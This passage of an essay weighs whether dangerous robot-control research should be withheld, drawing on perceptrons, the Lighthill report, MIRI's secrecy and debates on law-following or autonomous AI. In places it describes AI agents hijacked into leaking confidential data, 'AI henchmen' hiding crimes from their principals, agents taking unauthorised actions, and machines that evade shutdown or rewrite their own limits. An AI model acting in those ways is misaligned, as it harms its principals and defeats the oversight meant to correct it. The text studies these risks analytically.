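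| GPT-2 | Release of the full model | OpenAI | The model's writing | Nine months | Full release |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Some training, one release | OpenAI | Agents' unauthorised actions | 11 days to two months | Repairs and a new model |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Riskier training environments | Anthropic | Three incidents and faulty environments | Several weeks | New monitoring, for most |

Restraint held best when people could recognise the work they had agreed to stop. A biologist knows whether an experiment uses H5N1, and an editor in 1940 could usually recognise a paper on uranium, although the Berkeley paper was published because its authors had missed the connection. Robot control research has no such identifiable material. The same prediction software can steer a robot away from people or towards them, and an experiment may need only a cheap robot and a laptop.

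It also helped that few laboratories could do the work. Breit had to reach a handful of American groups, and the influenza pause needed only 39 signatures. Most robot control research doesn't meet this condition either, because universities, companies and hobbyists around the world can write controllers with free software. The largest learned policies are a partial exception because training one takes a lot of robot data and computing, but the weights of π0.5 are already public.

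The third condition is a stated end. Berg's letter asked for a meeting and specified what researchers needed to learn, and Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear. A deadline alone was less reliable, since the 60-day pause lasted a year. Robot control research could easily meet this condition, though nobody seems to have proposed a moratorium with a stated end. Researchers could, for example, withhold the code for a new ethical layer until several teams had tried to hack robots with and without it.

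These ten cases are a small and biased sample, since a scientist who quietly drops a project leaves little for historians to find. They also can't show that all three conditions are necessary, because the restraint on GPT-2 lasted nine months even though a competent outsider could copy the model, and secrecy about fission lasted for years without a fixed end date. Still, a group that wanted to withhold a robot control architecture would start with control over only one condition, the end date, and choosing a good one would not stop another laboratory from publishing the same idea first.

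## Research abandoned after early negative results

Biologists paused the influenza and recombinant DNA experiments because they feared what the work might do. More often, research stops because somebody concludes that it doesn't work. An early negative result about a control architecture can mean any of three things:

- The approach doesn't work: a robot built this way fails at its task.
- The approach works but is dangerous: the robot does its task and hurts people along the way, or gives its operator a new way to hurt them.
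- Someone can turn the approach to the opposite purpose, as Vanderelst and Winfield did by changing one line of an ethical robot's program.

When an approach fails, publishing the result saves other researchers time, but there may be a case for a pause or secrecy if it works and is dangerous. If a robot's ethical layer can be reversed to harm people instead of helping them, the approach usually works, since a layer that predicted people's movements badly would be as poor at hurting them as at helping them. The possibility of reversal is mainly a reason to protect the part of the system that an attacker would change.

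When research shows that a safety measure doesn't work, it is especially easy to mistake that for evidence that the research is dangerous. The utility functions in *Corrigibility* failed to make a machine accept shutdown properly. A robot that relied on one of them could be dangerous, but that doesn't mean research on making machines accept shutdown is dangerous.

### A theorem about one kind of network

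In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns from examples. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes an early version with 400 inputs, arranged like a small retina. The inputs fed 512 "association units" through fixed connections, and these units fed eight output units through connections whose strengths, or weights, changed as the machine learned. Only this one layer of weights was adjustable. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that machines of this kind have severe limits.

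The simplest limit concerns a function called exclusive-or, which gives "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A robot with a contact switch on each of its gripper's two fingers might need this function to check its grip. If both switches are on, the robot is holding something, and if both are off, its hand is empty. If only one is on, the grip is bad.

A single unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the sum is above a threshold $t$. An input counts as 1 when its switch is on and 0 when it is off. To detect a bad grip, the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ would have to satisfy

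$$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t$$

The first condition keeps the unit off when the hand is empty. The next two switch it on when only one finger touches something, and the last keeps it off when both do. Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $2t$ is at least $t$, so $w_1 + w_2$ is greater than $t$. That contradicts the last condition, so training cannot find weights that work.

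One extra unit solves the problem. This "hidden" unit sits between the inputs and the output, switches on only when both inputs are on, and connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. Each switch connects to the output unit with a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The output unit then receives 1 when one finger touches something and $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ when both do. Olazaran shows that researchers knew years before the book that hidden units could do this, but they didn't have a good rule for training them.

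The book's harder theorems concern the whole machine. Minsky and Papert assumed that each association unit receives input from only a small part of the image. They proved that, on a large enough retina, such a perceptron cannot compute whether the number of black squares is odd or even, or whether a figure is all in one piece.

One proof about connected figures resembles the proof for exclusive-or. It starts with a long figure in two pieces. A change at the left end joins the pieces, and so does a change at the right end, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. If no association unit receives input from both ends, each change alone has to raise the machine's total above the threshold. Both together raise it further, so the machine wrongly classifies the two-piece figure as connected.

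These theorems are correct, but they don't apply to a network that can train its hidden layers. For those networks, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. But many AI researchers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, objected in a 1970 review that perceptron researchers saw the single-layer machine as a first step, while Minsky and Papert treated it as the finished design. He also pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots.

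### How the perceptron dispute ended

Olazaran argues that the book finished off a field that was already in trouble. Minsky had been making some of the same arguments at conferences since the late 1950s. Bernard Widrow, who led another neural network group, had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its neural network funding in 1966 and turned to robotics.

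Rosenblatt carried on with small grants from the US Office of Naval Research. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had much more money, but it backed symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Symbolic AI also suited the digital computers of the time, which were improving quickly. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and that he and Papert then set out to find out what the machines could do. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

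In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran attributes the official version of the debate, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, to the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. Papert (1988) also distanced himself from this version, writing that it gave him a part in a romance like a fairy tale. He maintained that more than half of his and Minsky's book *Perceptrons* reported what perceptrons can do.

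Olazaran explains well why people read too much into the theorems. He is less convincing when he treats technical superiority as a result of winning the dispute and never a cause. A single unit would have failed at exclusive-or regardless of who had the money, and the lack of a rule for training hidden units was a real obstacle. Back-propagation, which uses output errors to adjust those units, helped bring neural networks back in the 1980s. The learned policies that now control robots are networks with many hidden layers, the extension that Minsky and Papert expected to be sterile.

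### Lighthill's verdict on robots

British robotics suffered a similar setback in 1973, based on much weaker evidence than a theorem. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, had asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. He studied the field for two months, and the council published his survey with several responses as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, notes that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and cited no specific papers.

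Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and "building robots", which was supposed to connect the other two. He found respectable progress in the first two, but considered the results of robot-building disappointing worldwide. Even the eye–hand coordination that an octopus can learn had posed engineering problems he called "repellingly formidable".

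Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a robot has ten possible actions at each step, a planner that tries every sequence has to compare a million plans of six steps and a trillion plans of twelve. A faster computer can handle only slightly longer plans. Lighthill observed that programs succeeded only when people built in detailed knowledge of the task. That was a fair criticism of the general problem-solving programs of 1972, but it didn't rule out robots that learn such knowledge from data.

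His categories also biased his assessment against robots. He defined a robot as a device that mimics human functions without trying to replace people in useful work. A robot that did something useful therefore counted as automation, and one that helped to explain the brain counted as research on the nervous system. Because the robot category got little credit for its successes, its poor record is weak evidence against building robots. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that the category was basic research with its own aim of finding the mechanisms and principles behind intelligent behaviour.

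Lighthill also cited the ALPAC report, a 1966 review for the US National Academy of Sciences. It had concluded that enormous spending on machine translation had produced very little of use, and American funding for such work fell sharply afterwards. Lighthill doubted that commercially valuable translation programs would follow. Like his own survey, the ALPAC report described the systems of its day better than it predicted what later methods could do.

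His forecast for the next 25 years was partly right, since nobody built a general-purpose learning robot before 2000. But he also thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", and by the 1990s multilayer neural networks were reading handwritten cheques for banks.

### What happened to Freddy

The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) reports that Donald Michie, who led the robot work at Edinburgh, answered Lighthill by passionately defending that work and arguing for more funding. His group's best-known robot was Freddy II. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* describes a heavy arm hanging from an overhead gantry, with two cameras above a table that moved in two directions. The table's movement made the robot seem to travel through its surroundings.

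In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, Howe (2007) reports that Freddy II could pick parts out of a heap and assemble them. This was close to the factory automation that Lighthill considered promising. Howe, who led Edinburgh's AI department from 1977 to 1996, dates the robot to 1973. National Museums Scotland, which holds the robot, dates its development to 1973–1976. Either way, Lighthill's report did not end the project at once.

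Howe describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics that lasted a decade. In 1974 the university reorganised its AI research and moved Michie into a separate unit. For the next ten years the main department worked mainly on automated reasoning, models of thinking, children's learning and the theory of computation. Olazaran adds that the British funding cuts fell mostly on robotics, and that later American cuts affected Shakey, the mobile robot of the Stanford group that had already given up neural networks.

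The council cut money for robots partly because of Lighthill's evidence, but quarrels among the founders of AI at Edinburgh may also have contributed. They had disagreed for years about what the field was for, and Howe thinks the council ordered the review because it had heard about the quarrels. Lighthill himself mentions only a growing number of grant applications.

AI research at Edinburgh recovered unexpectedly after David Warren developed a version of Prolog, a logic-based programming language, that strongly influenced a large Japanese computing project. Britain responded to that project in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which funded new AI research. Edinburgh's department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. Its new robotics group then designed a hybrid control architecture, which combined hierarchical control with quick reactions to the surroundings, and used it for industrial assembly.

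### Research that MIRI first withheld and then dropped

In a rare case, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers helped write *Corrigibility*, kept a line of agent-design research secret and then gave it up. In 2017 it began building software to explore new foundations for AI. One aim was to find a method that would produce systems people could understand and direct, as an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks.

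In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Soares worried that nobody could predict what MIRI's ideas might lead to, although it had not found a dangerous design. He illustrated this problem with two examples from mathematics.

Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing a safety idea of that kind would be harmless. Probability theory can't classify images by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop machine learning. If MIRI's ideas were more like probability theory, they might help people build powerful systems before anyone could control them. It could take years to find out which kind they were, so Soares favoured long delays before publication.

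Soares also thought that secrecy helped people think. Researchers who worried about how an idea might be used tended to avoid thinking of it, and they reported that they thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats. The evidence for this is their own impressions. Soares expected the policy to make recruitment, fundraising and collaboration harder and to reduce useful outside criticism, but still thought it would speed up the research overall.

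In November 2018 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Six months later, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that research had "continued apace". But in December 2020 MIRI announced that its new directions had made limited progress and that its research leaders were shifting much of their attention to finding better ones. Soares judged that the work had largely failed.

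Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since speculative research often fails in public too. But outsiders can't learn much from it, because MIRI gave them only its conclusion, not the ideas it tried or where each one failed. Anyone who read *Perceptrons*, by contrast, could see the gap between the theorem and the conclusion, and could look for a way to train hidden units.

It is also unclear whether the secrecy prevented any harm. Ideas that don't work are usually hard to misuse, but an idea that fails to make a system safe can still help someone make it more capable.

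### What one pilot can justify

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how little one alarming pilot study can establish. Suppose that 10% of research lines on robot control are dangerous. A pilot flags 80% of the dangerous lines, but also 30% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 lines, 100 are dangerous and the pilots flag 80 of them. They also flag 270 of the 900 safe lines. The chance that a flagged line is dangerous is therefore

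$$\frac{80}{80 + 270} \approx 23\%$$

If a second, independent team tests the 350 flagged lines, it will flag 64 dangerous ones and 81 safe ones. A line with two flags has a 44% chance of being dangerous. If the second team doesn't flag a line, its chance falls to about 8%, lower than before anyone ran a pilot.

A second flag is much stronger evidence of danger if it is independent of the first. If the second team uses the same robot and code, a safe line of research that has been falsely flagged once might be falsely flagged again 70% of the time. In that case, two flags raise the chance that the line is dangerous to only about 25%. Repeated trials in one laboratory are even weaker evidence. The three replications in each condition of the Nao experiment shared a program, an arena and a scripted "human", so they should count as one pilot.

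Whether a flag justifies stopping depends on the stakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe line is worth 10 if it continues, a dangerous one does harm of 20, and pausing for one more pilot costs 1. After the pause, the researchers resume only if the new pilot finds nothing and continuing is then worth more than closing. The average value of each choice is:

| Flags so far | Chance of danger | Continue | Pause for one more pilot | Close for good |
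|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Two | 44% | −3.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Three | 68% | −10.3 | −1 | 0 |

After one flag, pausing is slightly better than continuing and much better than closing. After two, continuing is not worth the risk, but another pilot is still better than permanently closing the line of research. Only the third flag justifies closure, because one clean result would no longer be enough to make continuing worthwhile.

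If the harm from a dangerous line of research were 200 instead of 20, continuing would be a mistake even before the first pilot, and a line with one flag would need two clean results in a row before work could resume. This reasoning assumes that rival laboratories pause too and that the team spends the pause testing. If either assumption fails, the team loses time without getting the information.

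The decision to withhold research depends on how dangerous it is. When a pilot study gives evidence only that an approach doesn't work, continuing usually risks money and time, so a funder can spend less on it without asking anyone to stop. A funder can also keep a few groups going without believing that the approach will probably succeed.

### Why closing a field preserves its mistakes

When researchers wrongly decide that a safe line of research is dangerous or useless, they stop doing the experiments that could correct them. They will probably discover if a line they thought safe is dangerous, because they keep working on it, though perhaps after somebody gets hurt. In the example above, closing every line after one flag would close 270 safe lines, and most of the evidence in their favour would never appear.

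The people who could spot the mistake also move to other fields. Widrow went into signal processing and the Stanford group went into robotics, so few researchers had both the skill and a reason to answer Minsky and Papert. In an interview published in 1981, Minsky said that their book had left students nothing easy to work on, and that ten years had passed without another significant paper. He overlooked some, and Olazaran names researchers in Europe, America and Japan who continued through the 1970s, often on work closer to biology or psychology than to AI.

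The researchers who continued could do so because nobody had forbidden the work. A moratorium covering every laboratory would have stopped them too, so anyone who halts a line of research should say what result would reopen it and let someone look for it. For a suspect control architecture, this might mean that a few teams test fixes in simulation while everyone else waits.

### When publishing the result spreads the hazard

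Researchers can usually publish negative results without helping anyone do harm. The main exception is a failed attack. If a team reports that ten ways of overriding a robot's safety stop failed and an eleventh nearly worked, attackers learn where to begin. Researchers can also help others do harm by announcing that they abandoned a line of research because it is dangerous, since rivals then learn that the idea works.

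A demonstrated reversal is worth withholding only if it is hard to think of. Anyone who can read the formula in Vanderelst and Winfield's ethical layer can think of putting a minus sign in front of it, so publishing that change revealed very little. There would be more reason to withhold a method for making a popular household robot ignore the people around it. The researchers could tell the manufacturer first and publish the details once the robots had been repaired.

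Soares acknowledged that the later a group releases a result, the less time others have to build on it and the more likely they are to waste work finding it independently. A team whose pilot study had alarming results can reduce these problems by publishing the number of trials, the conditions and the rate of harm, while giving the code only to groups that will repeat the test. If the architecture merely failed at its task, the team should publish the code too, because someone else may see how to fix it.

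## Arguments for and against withholding an architecture

Some people object to a kind of control architecture before anyone has run a pilot study on it, because they expect obedient machines to serve tyrants or autonomous machines to escape control. These objections concern widespread use of the design, so they rest on premises that no one has tested in a laboratory.

### The people who might refuse

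Anyone who wants to seize power unlawfully needs help. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, point out that an elected leader who hopes to become a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse to help. If machines that never judge an order replaced these people, the leader would need far fewer willing helpers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a report on this danger in 2025. The post that announced it, *AI-enabled coups*, compares the danger to the more familiar fear that an AI system will seize power for itself.

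*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take control of the government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) extends the argument to AI companies, where a small group with very advanced systems might do what used to take many conspirators.

The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is to be exposed. Suppose, as an illustration, that each person involved has an independent 3% chance of exposing it. If the plot needs 100 people, the chance that at least one exposes it is $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. If obedient robots do the work of 90 of them, the chance falls to about 26%.

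*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower version that needs no plot. A government's police and soldiers come from the population, so if it harms the population too much, they might overthrow it or let others do so. Automated forces would weaken that limit, and better surveillance could help the state break up protests before they had any effect.

The check doesn't require most soldiers to refuse, so it can work even though human soldiers often obey unlawful orders. In the example above, 97% of people keep quiet and the plot still nearly always fails.

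A harder objection to answer is that the danger comes from the job and the number of machines, whatever their architecture. An obedient vacuum cleaner, for example, doesn't replace a soldier. Civilian research still matters because a government could put the software from a household humanoid into a police robot, but the check that human soldiers and police provide disappears only when the government fields a force of such robots. O'Keefe and colleagues would apply the restriction at deployment. In a Lawfare article, they propose that AI agents be used in high-stakes government work only if developers have trained them to refuse acts that break constitutional or criminal law.

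O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AIs with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that serves the person they work for. A henchman can obey the law most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, so a test that covers only ordinary orders might not distinguish it from a law-following AI. They write mainly about software that works through a computer, though their examples include systems that operate military drones or command soldiers.

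If a parliament allowed the police to shoot protesters, law-following robots might obey an order to do so more reliably than human officers would. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that many immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes requires immoral ones. They still prefer the law to a developer's own values, because people in a divided society will object when a machine overrides lawful requests to suit one company's views. That is a good reason where courts and elections can correct bad laws, but a poor one where the plotters write the laws.

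Another weakness is that robots running the same program all make the same decision, whereas human officers each decide for themselves. If someone has altered the program, or if it applies the constitution wrongly, every robot fails together. Giving robots the ability to refuse orders would therefore restore only part of the protection that human soldiers provide.

### Machines that escape control

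The case against autonomous machines starts from the opposite worry, that nobody will be able to stop them. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much a model decides:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. The model chooses which function to run and what inputs to give it.
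4. The model decides which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues would stop before the fifth level. At the first four levels, developers control the code the system can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. A fifth-level system writes and runs its own code, so it can create security holes that nobody foresaw and might override the limits people set.

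In "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (2025), Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues collected claims about AI agents from sources such as product descriptions, industry surveys and news articles, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. They concluded that greater autonomy increases risks to safety, security and privacy but can improve efficiency and helpfulness. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy. However, they did not measure how much harm systems at each level of autonomy cause.

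Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case strongly supports requiring an independent check before an irreversible act, but it is weaker evidence about autonomy in general because the computers only raised an alarm.

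Some of these risks also apply to obedient machines. In "hijacking", for example, a malicious outsider instructs an agent to send out confidential information. The agent fails by obeying the wrong person, so a system that could refuse might do better.

Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help scientists understand human intelligence, or that a general AI could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over a general AI. Keeping that control may mean giving up little, since a rescue robot at the fourth level can still choose its route and tools after losing its radio link. But human control doesn't help if the human is the would-be dictator from the first argument.

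The boundary is also less clear than it appears in the list. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and language models already write control code for some robots. Whether such a robot is fully autonomous depends on where its limits are set. Code written by the robot cannot remove a force limit built into the motor hardware, but it might remove one stored in a settings file. A designer can fix that by moving the limit into the hardware, which is easier than persuading everyone to withhold the architecture.

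### Who answers for the harm

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a different argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be just only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the programmer may have been unable to foresee it, the commander did not choose it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Welsh (2015), in *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, lists this "responsibility gap" among the main concerns about such weapons.

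The usual answer is to assign responsibility in advance. A law could make whoever deploys a robot pay for all the harm it does, as owners of dangerous animals often must. Someone who shares Sparrow's view can reply that paying is different from deserving blame, and that a commander who took every reasonable precaution has committed no crime. The same is true of many aircraft accidents, yet nobody concludes that engineers should stop designing aircraft. The argument has more force for weapons, which are supposed to kill, than for a robot that carries laundry.

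O'Keefe and colleagues give a more concrete example. A prison warden forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacist stops a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under US law, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and forged the note, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute covers only a "person", the staff did not know about the forgery, and the state in this example is immune.

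O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties on AI agents directly. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) considers the proposal's central innovation to be giving a machine legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. However, a machine with duties and no money can't compensate anyone. The prisoner would still need a statute that made the state or the system's owner pay, and a legislature could pass one without anybody withholding research.

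Obedience can also hide who is responsible. O'Keefe and colleagues note that an AI henchman might conceal its crimes even from the person it serves, to give that person plausible deniability. The responsibility argument is therefore a reason to keep records and assign liability for both kinds of machine, but it does little to show that either should be kept secret.

### Predictability and the right to refuse

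A commander who relies on a robot wants to know what it will do, which seems harder if the robot can refuse. Arkin (2011) acknowledges in *Military robotics and the robotics community’s responsibility* that armed forces may be reluctant to give robots a right to refuse orders.

*Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI* argues that people must choose between building limited machines that they can control and building truly autonomous ones that will find ways around shutdown programs and built-in moral rules. It recommends deferring autonomous machines until people are completely certain that such machines would be harmless.

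The dilemma is convincing for the essay's hypothetical robot, which has human-level intelligence and repeatedly redesigns itself, but it doesn't apply to every robot that can refuse an order. Arkin's ethical governor blocks an attack whenever its data show that the target is in a protected cemetery. A commander who has read that rule can predict the robot's refusal better than a frightened soldier's reaction.

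The conflict arises when a robot must interpret the law to decide whether to refuse an order. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to read and apply the law as people write it, because a short list of coded rules can't cover every crime. A robot that interprets laws could recognise an unlawful order that no programmer had thought of, but it might also refuse a lawful one for reasons its commander did not expect. For a robot strong enough to kill, a designer could reasonably combine a few absolute refusals, which anyone can test, with a rule that the robot ask a second person about doubtful orders.

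Some unpredictability is useful, though. A lawful commander may find it annoying that soldiers might refuse, but the same uncertainty deters an unlawful one.

### Robots that refuse but always stop

A designer can give a robot the ability to refuse orders without giving it the ability to resist a shutdown. A kitchen robot might refuse to carry a knife towards the chef, but still stop whenever its operator presses a button. The safest arrangement keeps the stop circuit outside the software that evaluates orders, so that a wrong judgement cannot prevent a shutdown.

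| Design | The operator gives a harmful order | The robot makes a harmful choice |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | The robot carries it out | The operator can stop it |
| Refuses, and resists being stopped | The robot can refuse | The operator may be unable to stop it |
| Refuses, but always stops | The robot can refuse | The operator can stop it |

This combination includes both the refusal that O'Keefe and colleagues want and the reliable override that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. It also weakens the claim that people must choose between tyranny and runaway machines, because a malicious operator whose robot refuses is left with an idle robot.

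The design still fails when inaction causes harm. A cruel warden could switch off the robot that brings a prisoner's medicine. A malicious owner could stop the robot, remove its refusals and restart it. The robot must also stop in a safe position, since one that freezes while lifting a patient might drop her. Someone has to decide who may stop a robot. If any passer-by can stop a police robot, criminals will, but if only one general can, the general can disable every robot that might protect parliament.

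A separate stop circuit also doesn't remove a machine's incentive to keep people away from the button, the problem *Corrigibility* examined. A robot with simple planning and little freedom of movement probably has few ways to act on that incentive. A more capable robot would need to be tested for it.

### How withholding one design favours the other

If researchers withheld methods for making robots refuse orders, hospitals, factories and armies would still buy robots, but those robots would be more obedient. Withholding obedient designs would not make robots less obedient, because designers could still leave out the part that judges orders, and they don't need the withheld research to do that.

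Commercial incentives also favour obedient systems. O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for AI henchmen, because a user who wants to cut legal corners will see every legal constraint as "a tax on the principal's goals". Developers therefore have less reason to build law-following systems unless the law requires it. Withholding research on how systems can refuse orders would make the safer product more expensive and weaken that incentive further.

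Restraint aimed at fully autonomous machines could backfire in the same way if its terms were too broad. A moratorium on robots that "make their own decisions" would cover the kitchen robot that refuses an order as well as a machine that sets its own goals. The wording would have to distinguish the ability to refuse an action from the ability to start one that nobody ordered.

### Reasons for withholding neither

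Roboticists who oppose both kinds of restraint often begin by noting that military and civilian robots share most of their parts. Arkin warns colleagues that if they create a valuable technology, "someone, someday, somewhere will put it to use in military systems", whoever paid for the research. He wants them to admit their part in this and lead the public debate.

People who favour a ban on autonomous weapons can accept all of that. By August 2015, more than 2,400 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter calling for such a ban. According to Welsh, the letter covered only offensive weapons, not defensive ones such as guns that shoot down missiles. A ban on a finished weapon would still allow its navigation software to be used in ambulances. This reply works less well for an architecture, because an architecture is itself one of the parts that weapons and civilian robots share.

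Another argument is that rivals will proceed anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues make it against a simple ban on government use of AI agents, because foreign competitors might not hesitate to use them and the US government might then feel forced to follow. The open letter drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. It warned that if one major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable" and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

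If every government would rather nobody had a weapon than everybody had it, the willingness of others to build it is a reason for a treaty. But each government must be able to check that the others comply. Inspectors can count missiles, and perhaps armed robots, but they can't count copies of a planning program. The argument that rivals will build the technology anyway is therefore much stronger against a treaty on control software than against one on visible weapons.

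Defenders also need to know how dangerous designs work. O'Keefe and colleagues note that, as AI systems improve, people may no longer be able to judge the systems' actions unaided and may need trusted systems to monitor untrusted ones. If researchers withheld work on autonomous agents, the trusted systems might lag behind the ones they monitor. Supporters of withholding could reply that researchers can share the work privately with defenders. That is feasible when one manufacturer can repair every affected robot, but much less so when thousands of small companies have adapted the same software.

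### Whether robots could fight more lawfully

Arkin argues that withholding an architecture could lead to more civilian deaths, because robots with the right moral constraints could behave better than human soldiers, though he doesn't claim they would behave perfectly. Soldiers commit atrocities partly out of fear, anger and frustration, which robots don't have. Robots can also combine information from more sources than a person can, and do it faster.

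Critics deny several of the premises. Welsh lists their objections: robots can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, can't judge whether a military gain justifies the expected civilian deaths, and shouldn't make decisions to kill at all. Welsh replies that AI researchers are best placed to work on such problems, and that the choice between humans and robots should be based on experiments. That is a fair answer to the first two objections, but experiments can't resolve the third, which doesn't depend on how accurate the robot is.

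The evidence for Arkin's hope is also weak, because his group tested the governor only in simulation and gave it correct facts about its targets. He concedes that cheap robotic forces might make governments more willing to go to war. If robots cut civilian deaths in each war by 40% but the number of similar wars rose by more than two-thirds, more civilians would die in total. Nobody knows either figure, and researchers can measure only the first in a laboratory.

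Armies might also adopt the robots without the ability to refuse orders. Arkin's case depends on weapons that refuse unlawful attacks, and he lists military reluctance to allow this among the counterarguments. If refusal would bring the benefit he expects but armies won't allow it, publishing methods of refusal would be worthwhile but fielding the weapons would not. Arkin's position is compatible with this, since he says he is "not averse" to banning lethal autonomous systems outright. Welsh objects that the open letter amounts to telling researchers to abandon the subject, but a ban on use could still allow research.

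### The unilateralist's curse

Even researchers who agree on every value can disagree about whether releasing a design is safe, and somebody has to decide. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine what happens when any member of a group can act alone. If each member has a probability $p$ of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ members acts is

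$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose five laboratories have each developed the same dangerous controller, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is safe to release. The chance that at least one releases it is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. Even if none of them is selfish or unusually careless, the laboratory with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction is often a bidder who overestimated the prize.

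The probability $p$ depends on how bad the act really is. In the paper's model, each member's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each member has about a 16% chance of thinking the act worthwhile. With four members, the chance that someone acts is about half.

The same reasoning applies when any one party can block something good. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the god Baldr can return from the dead if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. If five review boards must all approve a harmless piece of robot research, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%.

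The choice of rule therefore determines which mistake is more common. For five independent laboratories that each make either mistake 10% of the time, the results are:

| Who decides | Dangerous work gets out | Safe work stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen laboratory decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| A majority vote decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one laboratory can block | 0.001% | 41% |

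A vote looks excellent here because independent errors tend to cancel, but laboratories that read the same papers and test on the same robot will often make the same mistake. If their errors were identical, all four rules would be wrong 10% of the time.

Robot control research is mostly in the first row, because any group can post its code. A researcher who holds back alone can't prevent others from releasing, but one tempted to release alone should ask why the others haven't. Bostrom and colleagues call the general remedy the principle of conformity, which says that members should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They could pool their evidence, hold a vote, follow an existing institution, or raise their own standard of proof. In one version of the model, instead of acting on any estimate above zero, a member should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54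 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four.

If only researchers who can build a design vote on withholding it, the vote may leave out many who thought it dangerous and so never learned to build it. Bostrom and colleagues also consider including everyone the decision would affect. For a household robot, this might include care workers and patients as well as engineers.

The best-known objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have made history better overall, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that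 in earlier centuries excessive respect for authority may have offset the curse. Modern science rewards whoever publishes first, so such respect may no longer offset it.

A soldier who refuses to join a coup exercises a single veto, as does a review board that blocks a paper. The formula used to show that five review boards with separate vetoes are too cautious also gives a plot involving 100 people a 95% chance of exposure. A single veto is valuable when a wrong act would be catastrophic and a wrong refusal would do little harm, and those conditions fit an order to fire on parliament much better than a paper on robot navigation.

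### Five tests for restraint

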